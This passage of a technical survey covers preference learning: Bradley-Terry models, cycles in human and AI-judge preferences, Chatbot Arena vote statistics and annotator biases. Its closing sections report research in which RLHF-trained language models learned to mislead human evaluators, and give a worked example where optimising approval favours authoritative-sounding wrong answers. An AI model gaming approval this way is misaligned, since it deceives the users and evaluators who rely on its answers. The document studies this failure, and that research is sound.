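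Researchers can't measure regret in a study like this, because no one knows the wearer's best gait or how far the tested gaits fell short of it. They can instead ask the wearer for new comparisons after the learning has ended, without revealing which gait the algorithm chose. If the chosen gait is compared with random gaits, its win rate estimates its Borda score. If it wins nine of ten such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even if it won every comparison, that would show only that it beats typical gaits, not that it is the best one.

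Repeating some pairs would show how consistent the wearer is, and keeping some answers out of the fit would show whether the Bradley-Terry model predicts them. Both checks use up trials, and the wearer has to walk in the machine for each one.

Comparing two ways of choosing pairs is harder still. The cleanest experiment would run both methods with the same wearer, who would then compare the two final gaits. If wearers favoured one method's gait 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These would have to come from many wearers who had each gone through both procedures, rather than from one wearer repeating the final comparison, because one method can produce the better gait by chance in a single run.

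## Measurements of human preferences

Asking people the same question many times is easy with gambles printed on cards but burdensome in an exoskeleton study. Since the 1960s, psychologists have repeated questions about gambles to test whether people's choices are transitive, as they should be if they reflect a hidden reward. Developers of language models have millions of human comparisons, but usually only one or a few answers for each pair, so their data test the assumptions less directly.

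### Cycles in the laboratory

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles that might lead people into cycles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked nearly alike except for their prizes. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will take the larger prize in every neighbouring pair, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The chances for a and e differ too much to ignore, so the same person may choose e over a, which completes a cycle. Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test, selected the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern,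 and had each choose 20 times from every pair. Most of the eight produced cycles.

Later researchers disputed whether these cycles were more than noise. Someone who picks at random from each pair of three options creates a cycle a quarter of the time. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more accurate statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight participants.

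Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, offered another explanation. A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but not always the same one, in which case the choices they make most often can still form a cycle. Such a mixture has to obey a limit. For any three options,

P(a beats b) + P(b beats c) + P(c beats a) ≤ 2,

because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements. In a new experiment with 18 participants and similar gambles, mixtures of consistent rankings accounted for nearly everyone's choices. Birnbaum objected that the test treats repeated choices as independent, which they are not if people change their minds slowly.

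The original A, B, C table has a sum of 0.6 + 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.95, and a group of consistent people can produce it. In the version with a cycle, C beats A with probability 0.6, which raises the sum to 2.15, and no mixture of consistent people can produce that table. A milder cycle, in which each option beats the next 60% of the time, has a sum of 1.8 and could come from consistent people.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The fit used the equivalent of 2.6 equally common rankings. The regret proofs don't depend on what causes a preference cycle, but the cause matters when choosing an objective, since a developer could serve several groups separately if each has consistent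 preferences.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky's experiment, among other work, for the claim that real preferences often form cycles. The experiment is weak evidence that cycles occur often, because Tversky chose both the gambles and the participants to make them likely.

### Disagreement and ties

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often annotators disagree about language-model responses, using two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs, and their scores favored different responses in 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone saw at most a slight difference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs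 and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides had a strong preference.

This much disagreement is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. If each of four annotators independently picks the better response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, they fail to agree unanimously on about 40% of pairs. The reasons for disagreement are more troubling for the model. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

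| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes reflect lasting differences between people, whose pooled answers need not follow a Bradley-Terry model even if each person's do.

Developers often replace individual annotators' answers with a majority vote, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. If three independent annotators each have a 60% chance of preferring a response, it wins the vote 65% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, it wins 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in trained reward models. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response a 66% chance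 of winning on average, compared with 58% for a model trained on every label. With either kind of training, predictions were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

Opposite verdicts from different groups of annotators seem less common. In an appendix, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports having trained experts and members of the public judge the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie.

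People often declare ties when they are allowed to, but the usual dueling-bandit theory does not include ties as an outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that ties made up 20.4% of 1.37 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote on the answers. A learner can count a tie as half a win for each side, but the fitted rewards then also depend on how readily people declare ties.

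None of these datasets can show how often people's preferences among answers form cycles. Detecting a cycle requires comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt, and MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Arena mostly have two. Even with three answers, scores like those in HelpSteer2 cannot show a cycle within one annotator's judgments, because numbers always have an order.

### How well a single score predicts votes

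Chatbot Arena gives each language model one Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether such scores predict the results between related models. Their main dataset contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. They fitted the formula

log-odds that i beats j = k · (s_i − s_j),

where s_i and s_j are the two scores and k depends on how closely the models are related. Under the Bradley-Terry model, k is 1 for every pair.

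| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated (the reference) | 1 | | 1 |

These figures exclude ties. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive duels with Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied a 60.3% win rate. The 2025 dataset is much smaller, with 136,000 votes on 53 newer models, but its three multipliers still jointly differ significantly from 1.

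One explanation is that related models share quirks. If both answers use bullet points, a voter who dislikes them will mark both down, so the dislike cancels out and other differences decide the vote. If reactions to unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between a voter's reactions to two versions of one model. Ratings from another dataset, PRISM, fit this explanation. Among 1,396 people who rated two to four answers side by side, the unexplained parts of their ratings were correlated at 0.50 for two versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. However, Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell whether the effect arises within individual votes or from pooling voters with different tastes.

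Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, also found that Arena votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model, with a cyclic component larger than sampling noise. Preferences can have a cyclic component without forming a cycle. In the original A, B, C table, A beats B and C, and B beats C, but there is still a cyclic component because the log-odds do not add up as the model requires. Xing attributes such departures to limited attention, which makes some differences harder to notice than others. Bakshi and colleagues object that this would make votes between near-copies less decisive, when in fact they are more decisive.

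These departures hardly affect predictions. On held-out votes, a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties has an average log-loss of about 1.05, compared with 1.10 for treating a win, a loss and a tie as equally likely, so individual votes are very noisy. Bakshi's correction for related models adds six parameters and lowers the loss by only about 0.001, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. Flexible alternatives, including a general preference model with four parameters per language model, lower it by at most 0.0002 overall and do worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of models absent from their training data.

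The ranking barely changes either. On the 2023–24 votes, the corrected order has a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no two related models swap places. The correction matters mainly for estimating the exact odds between two similar models. In simulations, about 260 direct duels were enough to estimate that win rate to within three percentage points, while estimates based on other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes they used. This is another reason to compare good candidates directly.

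Arena scores describe models averaged over many prompts, whereas the reward in RLHF applies to one answer to one prompt. There is little evidence about individual answers. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, pairs written by the same policy had a multiplier of 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone. If the effect is real, it would matter for online RLHF, where both responses often come from the current policy.

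Huang and colleagues tested reward models on individual answers. They trained each kind of model on 80,000 comparisons, labeled partly by AI models, and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to pick the best of four answers. The hybrid model in the table adds a cyclic term to a Bradley-Terry reward.

| Preference model | Accuracy, Gemma 2B | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
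| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, 2 + 1 dimensions | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid, 4 + 1 dimensions | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The general preference model is no better than Bradley-Terry overall, and the hybrid is about one point ahead of the best alternative. The table has no error margins, and removing one of the hybrid's constraints changed the larger model's accuracy by as much as one point in either direction. Huang and colleagues also point to the hybrid's one-point lead on questions with several acceptable answers. All the percentages in that category are multiples of 1/102, so this lead appears to come from a single question.

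A test of picking the best answer cannot show whether people have cyclic preferences, because giving each answer a single score is enough to pass it. Researchers who want cyclic data have therefore constructed it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles from answers that already have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, answer A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 examples each, show that a model can learn cycles, but they don't show that annotators produce them.

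### Cycles among AI judges

Researchers have directly measured cycles in AI judges' preferences, because they can ask a judge about every pair of answers to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured these cycles for four sets of three models on the AlpacaEval prompts. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three newer judges on long answers to questions.

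| Judge | Study | Share of non-transitive judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of cycles is close to the 25% that random choices would produce. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were about equally good, as one would expect if many of its cycles come from near-ties. Individual prompts produced cycles, but the average win rates of 20 models contained none. The two studies count cycles slightly differently. Jahan and colleagues call a triple testable only if two of the judgments form a chain, and if their rates use only those triples, random choices would produce cycles 50% of the time.

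More capable models tend to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies models' own choices rather than how they grade answers, finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate across 20 models in a test based on Quora. Part of this correlation comes from weaker models that favour whichever option is in a particular position. Without the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 in the Quora test, but only −0.25 and not statistically significant in a second test.

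Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. They found significant violations of strong transitivity even with the wording and order of the question held fixed, so position bias does not explain all of the inconsistency. They suggest that a model draws on several consistent rankings, much like a group of people with different values. This explanation cannot be complete, because one model's comparisons of city populations required nearly five rankings, although there is only one correct order. Their method also became less reliable at five rankings in tests on simulated data.

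These rates matter for experiments such as the original test of XPO, in which a judge compared pairs of answers, but they don't apply to people.

### Clips of behaviour

For robots and games, annotators often compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual model applies Bradley-Terry to the total reward in each clip, but people seem to judge clips differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The paper calls this shortfall regret, though it is measured over a single clip rather than a learner's whole run.

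Suppose an agent is walking to a goal and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. But in the second clip the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started, so that clip has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. If the model uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same point with another pair of clips whose total rewards are both −2.

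In their experiments, Knox and co-authors found that the regret model described human choices better than total reward did, and that the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. They leave open whether these findings hold in general and in deep learning.

The finding matters for PROSTO and RPO, the algorithms for sequences of decisions, because their proofs assume that people's answers depend on total rewards. If both attempts start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the two models make the same predictions, since the best possible total is the same for both attempts and cancels in the comparison. Their predictions can differ when clips start in different states or stop partway. Complete responses to the same prompt share a starting state and run to the end, so this objection does not affect the standard form of RLHF for language models.

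### Length, order and confidence

A reward model can also learn to favour features that have little to do with quality. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that annotators favour longer responses on average, although their own data show that individuals often disagree about length. AI judges favour longer responses more than humans do. In the test by Jahan and colleagues, when GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it favoured the longer answer in 59% of cases, compared with 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for Llama 4 Scout.

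Order can matter even when the options are identical. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair 40% of the time and the leftmost 12%. Jahan and colleagues found that swapping two answers lowered AI judges' agreement with human choices by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout, but had little effect on GPT-4o.

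Showing answers in random order evens out position bias but not the effect of a confident tone, because the tone is part of the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by having models write in more or less assertive styles. Judged against expert checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text than in cautious text.

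Accuracy may also have only a modest influence on which answer people prefer. Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine qualities and used the differences in scores to predict human choices in a sample of about 5,000 comparisons. The weight was 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.05 for factuality. These weights are not strictly comparable, because the scores have different ranges and come from software, which has difficulty checking facts. Much of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, whose readers may not have checked the answers.

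### When the order is enough

A reward model can identify the single best response without predicting every win rate correctly, as long as it ranks that response first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its training objective as requiring only that pairs be ordered correctly, although the loss also depends on the size of the reward differences.

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward differences also matters, but a uniform error in scale is harmless in practice because developers choose β by experiment. If every reward difference is 37% too large, the resulting policy is the same as if β were divided by 1.37.

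An uneven error can change the order of the options. Xing gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators favour the better option in every pair, but they notice the difference between the second and third most easily. If each pair has the same number of duels, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second option first. The A, B, C table shows the same pattern, but here the annotators don't disagree about what is good. The multipliers in the Arena votes are also uneven, but they are close enough to 1 that the order does not change.

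### Approval and correctness

Even a perfect preference model predicts only what people approve of. Xing notes that a consistent bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, can fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If r is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for its style, win probabilities depend on differences in that sum, and the fit will be excellent. Testing the model on further comparisons cannot reveal the bias, because it affects those judgments too.

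In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and co-authors (2024) trained language models with RLHF, asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes, and compared those judgments with the correct solutions. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at solving the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, but annotators in ordinary data collection also work quickly.

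A better optimizer would have raised approval further. Suppose a question has three possible answers. A plain correct answer has an approval reward of 1, a wrong answer that sounds authoritative has 1.5, and an obviously wrong one has 0. The authoritative-sounding answer therefore beats the correct one in 62% of duels. The reference policy writes the authoritative-sounding answer only 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5%.

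| Policy | Average approval | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.51 | 49.5% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 1.37 | 25% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.2% |

Each optimal policy has zero KL-regularized regret by definition. An exploration bonus would make accuracy decline faster because the learner would find the authoritative answer sooner. A learner that never tried the authoritative answer would have high regret but would almost always be correct at these values of β.

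Collecting more comparisons may not reveal which answer is better. In Xing's model, an evaluator may fail to notice a large difference in quality, so the votes look like those for two nearly equal answers. If the evaluator's attention shrinks a true gap of 1 to an effective gap of 0.1, the better answer wins 52.5% of duels instead of 73%, and identifying it takes roughly 100 times as many duels. If the evaluator doesn't notice the difference at all, no number of duels is enough. Xing also proves that win probabilities alone cannot separate quality from attention and bias, because any reward function can fit the same data given suitable biases.

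Choosing more informative pairs helps only if annotators can see the relevant difference. If they can't, they need more help judging, such as more time, sources to check or the results of running a program. The LiveCodeBench experiment with DEPO avoided this problem by using test cases to decide each duel, but that works only where a computer can check the answer, and only to the extent that the tests cover what matters.
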